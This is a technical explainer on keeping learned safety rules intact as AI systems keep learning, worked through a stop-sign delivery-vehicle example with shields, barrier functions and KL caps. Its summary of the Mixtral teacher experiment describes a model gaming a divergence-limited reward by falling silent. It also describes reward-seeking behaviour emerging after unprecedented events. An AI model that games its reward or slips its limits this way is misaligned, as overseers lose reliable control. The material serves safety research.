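Suppose EWC is applied to a single weight θ whose old value is a, and the new task's loss is (h/2)(θ − b)², which is lowest at b. With EWC's penalty of (λF/2)(θ − a)² added, the total loss is lowest at θ = (hb + λFa)/(h + λF). If λF is nine times h, the weight moves a tenth of the way from a to b. It always moves some of the way, and it moves further if h is larger or b is farther from a, so EWC sets no upper limit on the change.

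Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on handwritten digits, shuffling the pixels in a different fixed order for each task. With ordinary training, the network lost the first task while learning the second. An equal penalty on every weight protected the first task but left the network too little freedom to learn the second. With EWC, it learned both. They also trained a network on ten Atari games in sequence, scoring each game up to a maximum of 1 for human-level play. The total score never reached 1 out of 10 with ordinary training, but with EWC the network learned to play several games. A replication with the same title by Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) confirmed that EWC greatly reduces forgetting and slightly slows the learning of new tasks.

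EWC can undervalue a safety rule because F_i is an average over the sample. If only one record in a thousand shows a stop sign, the weights that matter only at stop signs will seem unimportant. F_i also shrinks as the system becomes more confident. For a choice between stopping and rolling, it is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of stopping. This product is 0.25 for a vehicle that stops half the time and 0.0099 for one that stops 99% of the time, so the weights behind a well-learned rule can seem about 25 times less important than those behind a 50/50 choice. A small change to the weights would barely affect a confident decision, but repeated updates can add up to a large change. A developer can partly correct for this by calculating a separate penalty from stop-sign records and giving it a larger λ.

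### A limit on expected cost

EWC protects whatever the network learned before, safe or not. A constrained Markov decision process states the safety requirement explicitly. At each step t the system receives a reward r_t and a cost c_t, and training looks for the behaviour that

maximises E[Σ γ^t r_t], subject to E[Σ γ^t c_t] ≤ d

E means the expected value, γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later steps count less, and d is the limit. For the stop-sign rule, the cost could be 1 for each violation and 0 otherwise. One common method replaces the limit with a penalty. Training maximises reward minus μ times the excess cost, raising μ when the measured cost is above d and lowering it when the cost is below d.

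This method enforces only a soft rule, so individual violations can still occur, as Zhou, Yang and colleagues point out in *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), a survey of self-improving robots. The violations can also cluster. A vehicle limited to one violation per 1,000 stop signs could roll through the same sign every day if that sign accounts for one in 1,000 of its stops. Separate limits for different kinds of junction would reduce this problem. The method can also raise the fine only after observing violations, so a vehicle that learned this way on public roads would commit some there.

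### Experiments that combine safety and continual learning

*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether simulated robots could keep learning without losing their safety limits. It compared eight methods in three environments, with five runs of each. An earlier study from the same Vanderbilt University group, *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods* (2025), had compared only one safe method and one continual method.

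The first two environments used a two-legged "cheetah" and a four-legged "ant", which earned rewards for running. Each time step above a speed limit added 1 to the safety cost. Every million steps, the researchers removed or restored some of the robot's legs, so it had to learn to run again under the same speed limit. In the third environment, a robot arm had to turn off a tap, push a button and close a drawer without knocking over a coffee mug. The cost was the mug's tilt in degrees, and the task changed every two million steps.

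The table shows the main results. Forgetting is the drop in performance when a robot returns to an earlier task, as a share of what it had gained on that task. PPO is a standard reinforcement-learning method, and CPO and CPPO-PID are methods that limit expected cost.

| Method | Cheetah: forgetting | Cheetah: cost | Ant: forgetting | Ant: cost | Arm: tasks completed | Arm: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
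| PPO | 0.242 | 7,368 | 0.022 | 9,181 | 89% | 112,210 |
| PPO with EWC | 0.242 | 6,423 | 0.008 | 11,062 | 88% | 130,253 |
| CPO | 0.588 | 496 | 0.303 | 886 | 85% | 68,818 |
| CPPO-PID | 0.242 | 577 | 0.013 | 801 | 1% | 18,057 |
| Safe EWC | 0.180 | 393 | 0.051 | 312 | 14% | 25,014 |

Reducing forgetting did not reliably preserve safety. Adding EWC to PPO reduced the ant's forgetting by more than half, but its safety cost rose by a fifth. The arm's forgetting fell from 0.440 to 0.366, while its safety cost rose by 16%. Safety costs varied so much between runs that these increases may be due to chance, but neither robot's measured safety improved. PPO had never learned the speed limit, so EWC was protecting weights that made the ant run too fast.

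The CPO results are more direct evidence that a robot can lose a limit it has learned. CPO's safety cost jumped when the arm's task changed from the tap to the button, although the rule about the mug stayed the same. It jumped again when the button task came up a second time. Coursey and colleagues saw more violations at the start of new tasks with every method they tested on the cheetah and ant.

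Safe EWC adds a penalty to EWC by subtracting five times the safety cost from the reward. It had the lowest safety costs for the cheetah and ant, but the arm completed only 14% of its tasks. CPPO-PID had an even lower safety cost on the arm, but this is weak evidence of safety because the arm completed only 1% of its tasks and so rarely got near the mug. Safety tests after an update should therefore also check that the system still does its job.

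Coursey and colleagues also tried moving the penalty from the reward into the training loss. The results matched those of PPO with EWC to the last reported digit, so the penalty seems to have had no effect. This is probably because recorded costs don't depend on the current weights, so adding them to the loss doesn't change the direction of training. Another variant gave less protection to weights that had been involved in violations, in the hope that the robot would forget its unsafe habits, but the cheetah's cost was still 6,294.

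These methods were tested in simulation with soft limits, and they received a signal when each task began. A delivery vehicle gets no such signal when traffic habits change. Zhou and colleagues describe an encouraging result on a physical robot from a method called Safe Continual Domain Adaptation, which combines a cost limit with a penalty on changing important weights. In the conditions tested, it reduced forgetting while keeping average costs under control.

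### A limit on divergence from the approved version

A developer can also limit changes in behaviour directly. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the new version π from the approved version π₀:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(a) ln(π(a) / π₀(a))

The sum is over the possible actions in a situation, and the result is measured in nats. The divergence is zero if the two versions choose each action with the same probability. The developer can subtract a multiple of it from the reward during training, or reject any update whose divergence exceeds a cap.

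A cap that sounds strict can still allow a large increase in rare violations. Suppose the approved version rolls through one stop sign in 10,000, and the developer caps the divergence at 0.01 nats per decision. If the new version rolls through with probability p, the cap requires

p ln(p / 0.0001) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) / 0.9999) ≤ 0.01

The largest p that satisfies this is about 0.0038, or 38 in 10,000, which makes the first term about 0.0137 and the second about −0.0037. A fleet that passes 200,000 stop signs a day could go from 20 violations a day to about 750 without exceeding the cap. The divergence stays small because the formula multiplies the logarithm of the increase by the probability of the action, which is still small. To keep the rate below 2 in 10,000, the developer would need a cap of about 0.00004 nats.

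The order of the two versions in the formula also matters. A cap of 0.01 on KL(π₀ ‖ π) would allow about 105 violations in 10,000. Only KL(π ‖ π₀) becomes infinite when the new version can take an action that the approved version never would, so any finite cap on it keeps that action impossible. But most neural networks give every action at least a tiny probability, so the developer would have to remove forbidden actions from the list of choices to get this benefit.

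A cap on the average over a whole trip is weaker still. If the limit is an average of 0.01 nats over 1,000 decisions, the vehicle can diverge from the approved version by 10 nats in total. Raising the probability of a violation from 1 in 10,000 to certainty uses ln 10,000, or about 9.2 nats. The vehicle could therefore run one particular stop sign on every trip, behave exactly like the approved version everywhere else, and still comply.

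Even if each update is limited to a small change, many updates can add up to a large one. Suppose the developer compares each new version with the *previous* one, again with a cap of 0.01 nats. If every update pushes the vehicle toward rolling through, as training on local traffic might, the violation rate can grow as follows.

| Updates | Highest possible violation rate | Divergence from the approved version, in nats |
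|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38% | 0.01 |
| 2 | 1.5% | 0.06 |
| 3 | 3.6% | 0.17 |
| 5 | 10% | 0.61 |
| 10 | 39% | 2.9 |

The total divergence is 29 times the 0.1 nats that the ten caps add up to. If the developer instead measures drift from the approved version, the rate can't rise above 0.38%, however many updates there are.

That protection lasts only until the developer approves a new version and starts measuring change from that version instead. Ten approved versions, each within 0.01 nats of the one before, could also raise the violation rate to 39%. Each approval therefore also needs an absolute limit, such as a maximum violation rate that stays the same for every version.

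### Keeping the weights inside a certified region

The strongest of these methods proves in advance that a whole range of weights is safe, then keeps the weights within it. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, define a safe region T around the current weights θ. If φ measures how badly a network does on an example (x, y), every set of weights in the region must satisfy

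E[φ(θ′, x, y)] ≤ δ for all θ′ in T

One approach keeps the weights within a box-shaped region, which gives each weight its own lowest and highest permitted value. Training can use any data and any method. After each step, the developer moves any weight that has left its range back to the nearest permitted value.

For example, suppose a tiny network stops a vehicle at a sign whenever its score, 2w₁ + w₂, is positive. Its weights are 1 and −0.5, so the score is 1.5. If each weight may move by up to 0.4, the lowest possible score is 2 × 0.6 − 0.9 = 0.3, so every network within these limits stops the vehicle. An update to 0.2 and −0.7 would lower the score to −0.3, and the vehicle would not stop. Clipping raises the first weight to 0.6, its lower limit, and the score becomes 0.5. Some updates to compressed models also keep each weight within an interval, but those intervals guarantee only that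 the developer can restore the original model. Here the developer chooses the intervals by checking what the network does.

In a larger network, the developer calculates the range of possible outputs layer by layer. This takes at most four times as long as running the network normally. But the calculation assumes that every neuron can reach its worst case at the same time, so it overestimates the range, and the overestimate grows with each layer. As a result, the early layers of a deep network may have to stay almost frozen.

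An algorithm searches for the largest box that passes, but the largest isn't always the most useful. The search tended to widen the ranges of weights that barely affected the output, while leaving almost no room for the weights the next task needed. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore stopped the search early and saved several boxes. When there are several earlier tasks to protect, the weights have to stay where the boxes for all those tasks overlap, so the room to learn can shrink with each new task.

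The proof also depends on the test examples. A random sample may be unusually easy, so the developer has to allow a margin for error. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, sets this margin at √(ln(1/β) / 2N) for a score between 0 and 1, where β is the accepted chance of error and N is the number of examples. With this bound, the developer would need about 1.5 million examples to show with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below one in 1,000. If no network in the box breaks the rule on any example, about 3,000 are enough under a sharper bound. In either case, the guarantee applies only to situations like those in the sample.

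### SafeAdapt

Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker applied this idea to reinforcement learning in *SAFEADAPT* (April 2026). The method starts with a system that is already safe on one task, called the source task, and a function that labels an action unsafe if it has any chance of leading directly to an unsafe state.

In the first phase, a program lists every situation in which at least one action is unsafe, together with the safe actions available there. The list doesn't depend on what the system usually does, so it includes situations that the current version would never reach.

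The second phase finds a box of weights within which the system always chooses a safe action. To do this, it calculates a lower bound on the total probability of the safe actions in each listed situation. If M is the largest number of safe actions in any of these situations, the bound must exceed

M / (1 + M)

Suppose three of four actions are safe. If their total probability is above 3/4, at least one of them has a probability above 1/4, and the unsafe action has less than 1/4. A system that always takes its most likely action therefore takes a safe one. The algorithm then makes the box as large as it can without breaking this condition. If the original system doesn't meet the condition, the algorithm stops.

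The third phase trains the system on the new task and clips the weights after every step:

θ ← clip(θ, θ_source − α, θ_source + α)

Here α holds the permitted change for each weight.

The proof rests on four assumptions:

- There is a finite number of situations and actions.
- Every listed situation has at least one safe action.
- The original system passes the probability test.
- The system always takes its most likely action.

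If these hold, every version produced during training is safe throughout the source task. The developer doesn't have to retest each version on that task or know how likely each action is to lead to each outcome.

Anisimov and colleagues tested SafeAdapt in two small grid worlds. In Frozen Lake, the agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole, and in Poisoned Apple it must collect good apples and avoid poisoned ones. In the new task, the holes or apples were in different places. The table gives averages over ten runs, and its safety figures are for the source task after training on the new one.

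| Training method | Frozen Lake: safe choices in listed situations | Frozen Lake: safe trips | Poisoned Apple: safe choices in listed situations | Frozen Lake: new-task reward | Poisoned Apple: new-task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 88% | 10% | 93% | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| EWC | 94% | 60% | 93% | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.96 |

The agent lost the safe choice in 12% of situations, which made 90% of trips unsafe because some of those situations lay on its usual route. On a larger 8-by-8 lake, SafeAdapt stayed fully safe on the source task but solved the new task only 88% of the time, while the other methods always solved it. The comparison tested EWC at only one strength, and a stronger penalty might have kept the agent safer but let it learn less.

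The most important gap in the proof is that the certificate covers the holes on the old map but not those on the new one. An agent gets no reward when it falls into a hole, so it usually learns to avoid the new holes, but nothing stops it from falling in while it learns. To protect the new task too, the developer would need labels for its unsafe actions and a system that is already safe on that task, and that system's box would have to overlap the old one. The proof also doesn't guarantee that the old box contains a system that can do the new task.

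It also leaves out exploration. Agents usually try actions at random during training, and a random choice can be unsafe even if the most likely action is safe. The labels also cover only the next step. Once a car is going too fast to stop at the line, it has no safe action left, so the labels would have to mark the earlier decision not to brake as unsafe.

The developer of a delivery vehicle can't check every possible camera image, but could certify a small component that decides when to brake, using simplified inputs. With 60 distance bands, 30 speed bands and 8 combinations of facts such as "stop sign present", the developer would have only 14,400 situations to check. But if learning makes the camera system miss stop signs, the certified component won't brake for them, even though it is working as certified. The developer would have to freeze the camera system or find another way to check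 it.

### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

SafeAdapt needs someone to label the unsafe actions. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) proposes a learner that instead stays close to a human demonstrator's behavior and asks for help when it can't tell what the demonstrator would do. It has no separate training phase and never needs to restart, so it suits a vehicle on a real road, which can't undo a crash.

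The learner keeps a list of possible models of the demonstrator and a probability for each. It considers only the leading models. A model qualifies if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the models ranked above it. For each action, the learner uses the *lowest* probability that any leading model gives:

π_learner(a) = min π′(a), over all leading models π′

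These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the learner asks the demonstrator to act. Suppose one leading model predicts that the demonstrator stops 90% of the time and rolls 10%, while another predicts 60% and 40%. The learner stops with probability 60%, rolls with probability 10% and asks with probability 30%. It updates its beliefs only when the demonstrator acts, so it doesn't treat its own behaviour as evidence of what people do.

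Two results make this useful. If the correct model is on the list with an initial probability w, it remains among the leading models forever with a probability of at least 1 − α/w. The learner also asks less and less often, because the expected sum of the cubes of its probabilities of asking is finite:

E[Σ θ_t³] ≤ |A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12)

Here θ_t is the probability of asking at step t and |A| is the number of actions. The learner may never stop asking completely.

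In a simulated travel agency, the learner recommended restaurants to three clients who would leave if the choices didn't match their tastes. It started with about half a million possible models of the human agent. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client left. About three-eighths of the steps called for a recommendation, so it asked for help with roughly 4% of its recommendations.

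Under the main safety theorem, anything that would have been extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in control is also unlikely with the learner in control. However, the bound is very loose. For 1,000 decisions between two actions, with w = 0.1 and α = 0.001, the theorem guarantees that the learner causes an event less than 1% of the time only if the demonstrator's probability of causing it is below e^(−3,000,000).

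For a single decision, the method's definition gives a much tighter limit. As long as the correct model is among the leaders, the learner is never more likely than the demonstrator to choose a given action. The learner asks for help with probability θ_t, and the demonstrator may then choose that action too. If the demonstrator would break a rule with probability v, the total probability of a violation is therefore at most v(1 + θ_t), which is never more than 2v.

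The guarantee is relative to the demonstrator, so it permits the demonstrator's own violations. The choice of demonstrator therefore matters more than the learning method. If the demonstrator rolls through 80% of stop signs, the learner can do the same and meet every condition of the theorem. It would rarely ask for help at such a familiar sign, and if it did, the demonstrator would probably roll through anyway. If the demonstrator is a trained safety driver who rolls through one sign in 10,000, the learner's rate at any sign is at most twice that.

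The method also needs a demonstrator who can respond in time and a list of models that includes the correct one. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the second requirement is often unrealistic, since no computer model exactly matches a person.

### Why staying close to a learned imitator can fail

A developer might combine these ideas by training an imitator on careful drivers, then improving its driving with reinforcement learning while limiting how far it can diverge from the original imitator. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that this can fail even if the drivers are perfect.

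A system can be close to the imitator without being close to the drivers. Suppose careful drivers never roll through, but the imitator gives rolling through a probability of 0.5%. The drivers' divergence from the imitator is only about 0.005 nats. A new system that also rolls through 0.5% of the time has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the drivers.

The deeper problem arises in new situations, where an imitator that handles uncertainty carefully can't rule out behaviour it has had no chance to observe. For every theory of how the drivers behave, there is another in which they behave the same way until some event E happens, and then do whatever earns the most reward. If E has never happened, both theories fit the records equally well. The second takes slightly longer to describe, so the imitator gives it less weight, but only by a limited amount. If its description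 is 20 bits longer, it keeps at least 2⁻²⁰ times the weight of the first, or about one in a million. Once E happens, reinforcement learning can switch to the reward-seeking behaviour while diverging from the imitator by about 14 nats in total, no matter how long that behaviour lasts.

More records of the same kind don't help much. They leave fewer events unprecedented, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event grows extremely slowly. Something as simple as an unusual road layout could still be unprecedented. The argument matters most where the reward is imperfect, such as a reward for fast deliveries that omits some of the risk to pedestrians.

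The proof concerns an idealised imitator that no computer can run, so the researchers also tested a real language model, Mixtral. One copy played a student, and a system trained by reinforcement learning played the teacher. The teacher's reward depended on how positive the student's replies sounded. The researchers capped the teacher's total divergence from ordinary Mixtral at 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token conversation.

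With a limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the scoring program counted each empty reply as neutral, worth half the maximum reward. The first few silences used much of the teacher's limit, but after that the imitator itself predicted more silence, so continuing used almost none. With a limit of 10 nats, the teacher stayed silent only some of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo rated ordinary Mixtral's teaching better than the 20-nat version's in 89% of comparisons and better than the 10-nat version's in 85%.

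A budget of 10 nats would allow behaviour that occurs in about one conversation in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers stay silent even that often. Making the conversations longer without raising the budget didn't make silence less common, so they recommend limiting the total divergence instead of the average per token. The experiment shows how a learner can exploit a simple pattern in an imitator, but it doesn't test the full theory, and silence is a mild failure.

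Cohen and colleagues propose measuring divergence from the cautious learner that asks for help. While the correct model is among its leading models, that learner's probabilities are never higher than the demonstrator's, so a system that stays within the cap on divergence from the learner also stays within the same distance of the demonstrator. Nobody yet has a practical way to build such a learner at the scale of a modern language model. Using several models and acting only where they agree might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic.

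Measuring the cap from the approved version avoids part of this problem, because testers can examine that version directly. But if that version learned to drive by imitation, its behaviour in new situations may be just as uncertain, and staying close to it there may not make the system much safer.

### Deciding what may learn

The proofs are strongest for small components with few inputs, so a developer has good reason to keep safety-critical decisions separate from the parts that learn freely. The table shows how the developer of the delivery vehicle might separate the two.

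| Part | What it may learn on its own | What needs human approval |
|---|---|---|
| Parking times and routes | Any estimate within a plausible range | Changing the range |
| Clearance when passing cyclists | Any value from 1.5 to 2.5 metres | A lower minimum or higher maximum |
| Prediction of other drivers | Nothing on the road; the developer retrains it on fleet records | Each new version |
| Decisions at junctions | Changes within a certified region, with total drift below a cap | A new region or a higher cap |
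| Recognition of signs and people | Nothing between approved versions | Each new version |
| Safety rules and their ranking | Nothing | Every change |

The ranges need both upper and lower limits, because too much caution can also be dangerous. A vehicle that learned to leave five metres around every cyclist might keep crossing into oncoming traffic. Limiting each part separately doesn't guarantee that the parts work together. Zhou and colleagues note that a new version of the component that interprets sensor data can invalidate safety evidence for the component that chooses actions, even if that component hasn't changed. The developer therefore has to reassess them together.

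An agent that works with text needs similar boundaries. A coding agent could be free to record where a project keeps its tests, but need approval to change its standing instructions, give itself access to new systems or save a note that creates an exception to a rule. Limits on changes to the model's weights wouldn't cover any of these actions.

The learning process must also be unable to change the limits, the safety requirements or the tests used to evaluate it. Zhou and colleagues warn that if one learned model both proposes actions and assesses their safety, the same mistake can affect the proposal and the assessment. They also distinguish between keeping an update and authorising its use on a physical machine. For example, a developer could let a vehicle's software produce and store new versions automatically every night, but require an engineer to authorise each one before it controls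 a vehicle on the road.

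## Checking each action with a component that does not learn

A developer can also let the learner change and use a shield to check each of its actions. A shield is a separate component that does not learn and that blocks or replaces unsafe actions before the system carries them out. Because it restricts the learner's actions rather than its weight changes, a shield can prevent a violation even after a bad update.

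The learner proposes an action and a fixed checker tests it. If the action fails, a simple fallback takes over. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe the checker as a filter that must keep the system safe and should otherwise change the proposed action as little as possible. The checker requires only the situation and the proposed action as input, not how the learner chose that action, so the developer doesn't have to verify the checker again each time the learner changes, which may be every few hours. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that this design limits the learner's authority but does not verify the learner itself.

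The learner can also be a person. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 fighter passed out during a turn at nearly 9g, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

### The last point at which the vehicle can stop

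Suppose the delivery vehicle approaches a stop sign at v = 10 m/s. Its brakes take τ = 0.2 seconds to respond and then slow it at b = 5 m/s². It travels 2 metres before the brakes respond and 10 metres while braking:

vτ + v²/(2b) = 10 × 0.2 + 10²/(2 × 5) = 12 m

The checker must therefore order full braking by the time the vehicle is 12 metres from the line, whatever the learner proposes. At 8 metres and 10 m/s, the vehicle hasn't broken the rule yet, but it can no longer avoid breaking it. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish the states that comply now from the smaller set in which the system can keep complying, and the checker has to keep the vehicle in the smaller set.

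The checker also has to calculate where a proposed action would put the vehicle at the next check, and accept the action only if the vehicle could still stop from there. If the checker runs every 0.1 seconds, a vehicle travelling at 10 m/s would pass a simple distance test at 12.5 metres but be at 11.5 metres by the next one, too close to stop in time. At that speed, the checker therefore rejects a proposal to hold speed at any distance under 13 metres, and a proposal to accelerate at 2 m/s² at any distance under about 13.5.

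The guarantee depends on the numbers in the formula. The table shows what happens if the checker triggers full braking when it estimates that 12 metres remain.

| What is wrong | Distance the vehicle needs | Speed as it crosses the line |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 m | It stops at the line |
| The line is 2 m closer than the estimate | 12 m, but only 10 m remain | 4.5 m/s |
| The brakes take 0.5 s to respond | 15 m | 5.5 m/s |
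| A wet road allows only 3 m/s² | 18.7 m | 6.3 m/s |
| Ice allows only 1 m/s² | 52 m | 8.9 m/s |

The checker works as designed in every row, but on the wet road the vehicle still enters the junction at 14 mph, seven times the speed Musk gave for Tesla's rolling stops.

### A shield built from a formal rule

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) generate the checker, which they call a shield, automatically from a rule written in temporal logic. The developer supplies the rule and a simplified model of how the surroundings can respond to each action. An algorithm then treats the problem as a turn-based game between the system and its surroundings, which the system loses if it ever breaks the rule. The algorithm finds every state from which the system can follow the rule forever, however the surroundings behave. The shield permits only actions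 that keep the system in those states.

One example in the paper is a water tank whose level must stay below 100 litres. An open valve adds up to 2 litres a second and has to stay open for at least three seconds. Those three seconds could add 6 litres, so the shield blocks opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, even though the rule doesn't include that limit. The algorithm produced the shield in less than a second from a game with 602 states.

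For the stop sign, each state would combine the vehicle's distance from it, the vehicle's speed and whether the vehicle has already stopped. The shield needs that last fact to let the vehicle cross after a full stop. The method covers only rules that are broken at a definite moment, so it couldn't enforce a duty to pull over "eventually", with no deadline.

A shield can give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can replace the learner's proposed action if that action is unsafe. Alshiekh and colleagues tested both methods on a simulated car that was learning to drive around a block. The car was still crashing at the end of training without a shield, but with one it never crashed and learned faster. In an Atari submarine game, a shield prevented violations without changing the learner's performance.

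The shield's weak point is its model of the surroundings. If something happens that the model rules out, the algorithm counts the game as won, so the shield guarantees nothing from then on. A very cautious model makes the shield too restrictive, because it blocks any action that could lead to a violation, however improbable. For example, if the model allows a pedestrian to appear anywhere at any moment, the vehicle can never move.

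### A control barrier function

That kind of shield accepts an action or replaces it, whereas a control barrier function can make small corrections. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, start with a function h(x) that is zero or positive when state x is safe. Every action u must then satisfy

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The condition allows the safety margin h to shrink quickly when it is large, only slowly when it is small, and not at all once it reaches zero. Among the actions that meet this condition, the filter picks the one closest to the learner's proposal by minimising ‖u − u_proposed‖².

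To allow for the limits of a system's brakes or motors, Ames and colleagues build h from a fallback manoeuvre and use the smallest margin that the manoeuvre would leave. For the stop sign, that is the distance left over after an emergency stop:

h = d − vτ − v²/(2b)

The distance d shrinks at rate v, and the speed changes at rate u, the vehicle's acceleration. If α(h) is simply h per second, the condition becomes

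u ≤ (h − v) / (τ + v/b)

| Distance to the line at 10 m/s | Margin h | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 18 m | 3.6 m/s² |
| 22 m | 10 m | 0 |
| 17 m | 5 m | −2.3 m/s² |
| 12 m | 0 | −4.5 m/s² |

If the learner proposes to hold its speed, the filter allows this until 22 metres and then starts to brake gently, so the vehicle has already slowed down by 12 metres. This is easier on passengers and on the driver behind than a sudden full stop. But the inequality does not record whether the vehicle has halted, so on its own it would hold the vehicle at the line forever. The developer still needs the formal rule to lift the barrier after a full stop, once there is a safe gap.

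If noise pushes the system slightly outside the safe set, h becomes negative and the same inequality requires it to rise again. Braking can restore a following distance that has become too short, but it can't undo crossing a stop line. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) extended the theory to cases where the real motion differs somewhat from the model. A margin for small differences wouldn't protect a vehicle that mistook ice for dry road.

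### Simplex and run-time assurance in aviation

The Simplex architecture switches from a complex controller to a simple, trusted one when the system nears a safety boundary. It is one form of what aviation engineers call run-time assurance. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) offers run-time assurance as an alternative to proving a complex function safe during design. ASTM requires the run-time assurance components to meet the level of assurance that a safety assessment sets. Engineers therefore shift much of the work of proving safety from the learner to the components around it.

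Auto GCAS shows how much those parts have to handle besides the safety boundary. Its requirements, in order of priority, were to do no harm, not to interfere and to prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to pilots' acceptance. One pilot warned that a single needless pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off. To find out what would feel needless, researchers asked pilots to fly toward the ground and pull up when they became uncomfortable. From the results, the designers aimed to have the system intervene only when less than 1.5 seconds remained. The system also doesn't act if a subsystem it depends on has failed, because bad navigation data could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull toward the ground.

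The delivery vehicle's developer would face the same choices. If the checker brakes for signs that aren't there, following drivers may hit the vehicle, and the operator may want to disable the checker. The developer also has to decide when to return control to the learner. If the checker did so as soon as its margin turned positive, the learner could accelerate again, and control could alternate between them until the vehicle reached the stop line. At a stop sign, the fallback should keep control until the vehicle has halted.

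The developer doesn't always have to prove the fallback safe in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks during operation. The vehicle could keep a complete stopping plan that has already passed the check, and accept the learner's next action only if a new plan from the resulting position also passes. Otherwise, it carries out the old plan. In one case study, neural networks kept groups of F-16s from colliding even though the networks occasionally issued unsafe commands.

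A checker can have faults too, so most designers keep it simple enough to verify. Hobbs and colleagues advise against adding one where a simple controller could do the whole job, because it adds cost and more parts that can fail. If a whole fleet runs the same checker, a software fault in it will be present in every copy. *GURU* (2026), which describes a system of software agents for engineering work, notes that this kind of fault is the main worry about shared failures in nuclear plants. Adding a second checker with a different design would reduce the risk.

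### Rules added after each crash

Developers can't foresee every danger, so some researchers have looked for ways to extend a shield over time. In *A Rule-Based Shield*, Shperberg, Liu and colleagues (2022) added rules after each new kind of crash in a driving simulator. Whenever the learner crashed, training paused while an expert, one of the paper's co-authors, studied a recording and wrote rules to block that mistake and similar ones.

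The rule against hitting the car in front used a published formula for the minimum safe distance:

d_min = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + ρa)²/(2b_r) − v_f²/(2b_f)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, and a is the rear car's highest acceleration during that time. The rear car brakes at b_r or harder, and the front car brakes at b_f or less. With a stationary obstacle and no acceleration, the formula gives the same 12 metres as before. If the learner might accelerate at 2 m/s² during the delay, the distance rises to about 12.9 metres.

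The simulator had six kinds of task, including merging, left turns and U-turns. Over five training runs, the expert needed 28 different rules in total, most of them in the first 40,000 steps of a run. The crash rate quickly fell to almost zero, and the learner earned more reward than one without a shield. Ten learners sharing one set of rules made almost ten times fewer mistakes in total than ten learners with separate sets. The expert also found an avoidable crash that the published safety model didn't cover, in which a collision between two other cars pushed one of them into the learner's path.

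The main drawback is that the learner has to crash before it gets a rule. That is acceptable in a simulator but not on a public road, where a developer would have to use near misses and simulated crashes instead. An advantage is that only a person can change the shield, but the guarantee against repeated mistakes depends on that person identifying the real cause and writing a rule broad enough to cover it.

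### Limits that adapt to forecasts

In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints*, Tomashevskiy (2026) argues that goals such as avoiding collisions should stay fixed while the limits used to meet them adapt. The method, LILAC+, estimates current conditions and forecasts how they will change. It uses the forecast to set limits such as the gap a vehicle needs before merging. It also tightens the limits if it forecasts faster change than the system has recently handled.

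Finally, it spreads what is left of a safety budget over the remaining steps. With a budget of 10 and 100 steps left, each step could use at most 0.1, or less if the forecast is risky. A budget like this suits a rule that tolerates small violations better than one that must always be obeyed, such as stopping at a stop sign.

Tomashevskiy tested LILAC+ on simulated motorway merging, with changes in traffic density, drivers' aggressiveness and sensor noise. The table gives averages over 30 runs.

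| Method | Time steps with a violation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 165.10 | 177.56 |
| Fixed constraints | 4.76 | 119.48 |
| LILAC+ | 1.55 | 109.70 |

LILAC+ had about two-thirds fewer violations than the fixed constraints and earned 8% less reward. It also kept slightly less clearance from other vehicles on average, which suggests it was more cautious at the right moments rather than all the time. However, LILAC+ read the traffic conditions directly from the simulator, whereas a real vehicle would have to infer them. The comparison also used only one fixed set of constraints, and a stricter set might have reduced violations too.

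If the forecasting model that sets the limits keeps learning, it needs limits of its own, because a bad update could loosen the ones it sets just when the learner needs them. Tomashevskiy acknowledges that the method's safety properties can fail if the forecasts are inaccurate or no safe action is available.

The objection is much stronger against loosening a limit than against tightening it. Suppose a fixed checker assumes a wet road and starts braking 18.7 metres before the line. A forecast of ice could make it start at 52 metres, and if the forecast is wrong, the vehicle brakes early. A forecast of dry road could make it wait until 12 metres, and if that forecast is wrong, the vehicle enters the junction at 6.3 m/s. A learned forecast can therefore add caution within reason, but one that relaxes the fixed limit needs as much assurance as the checker itself.

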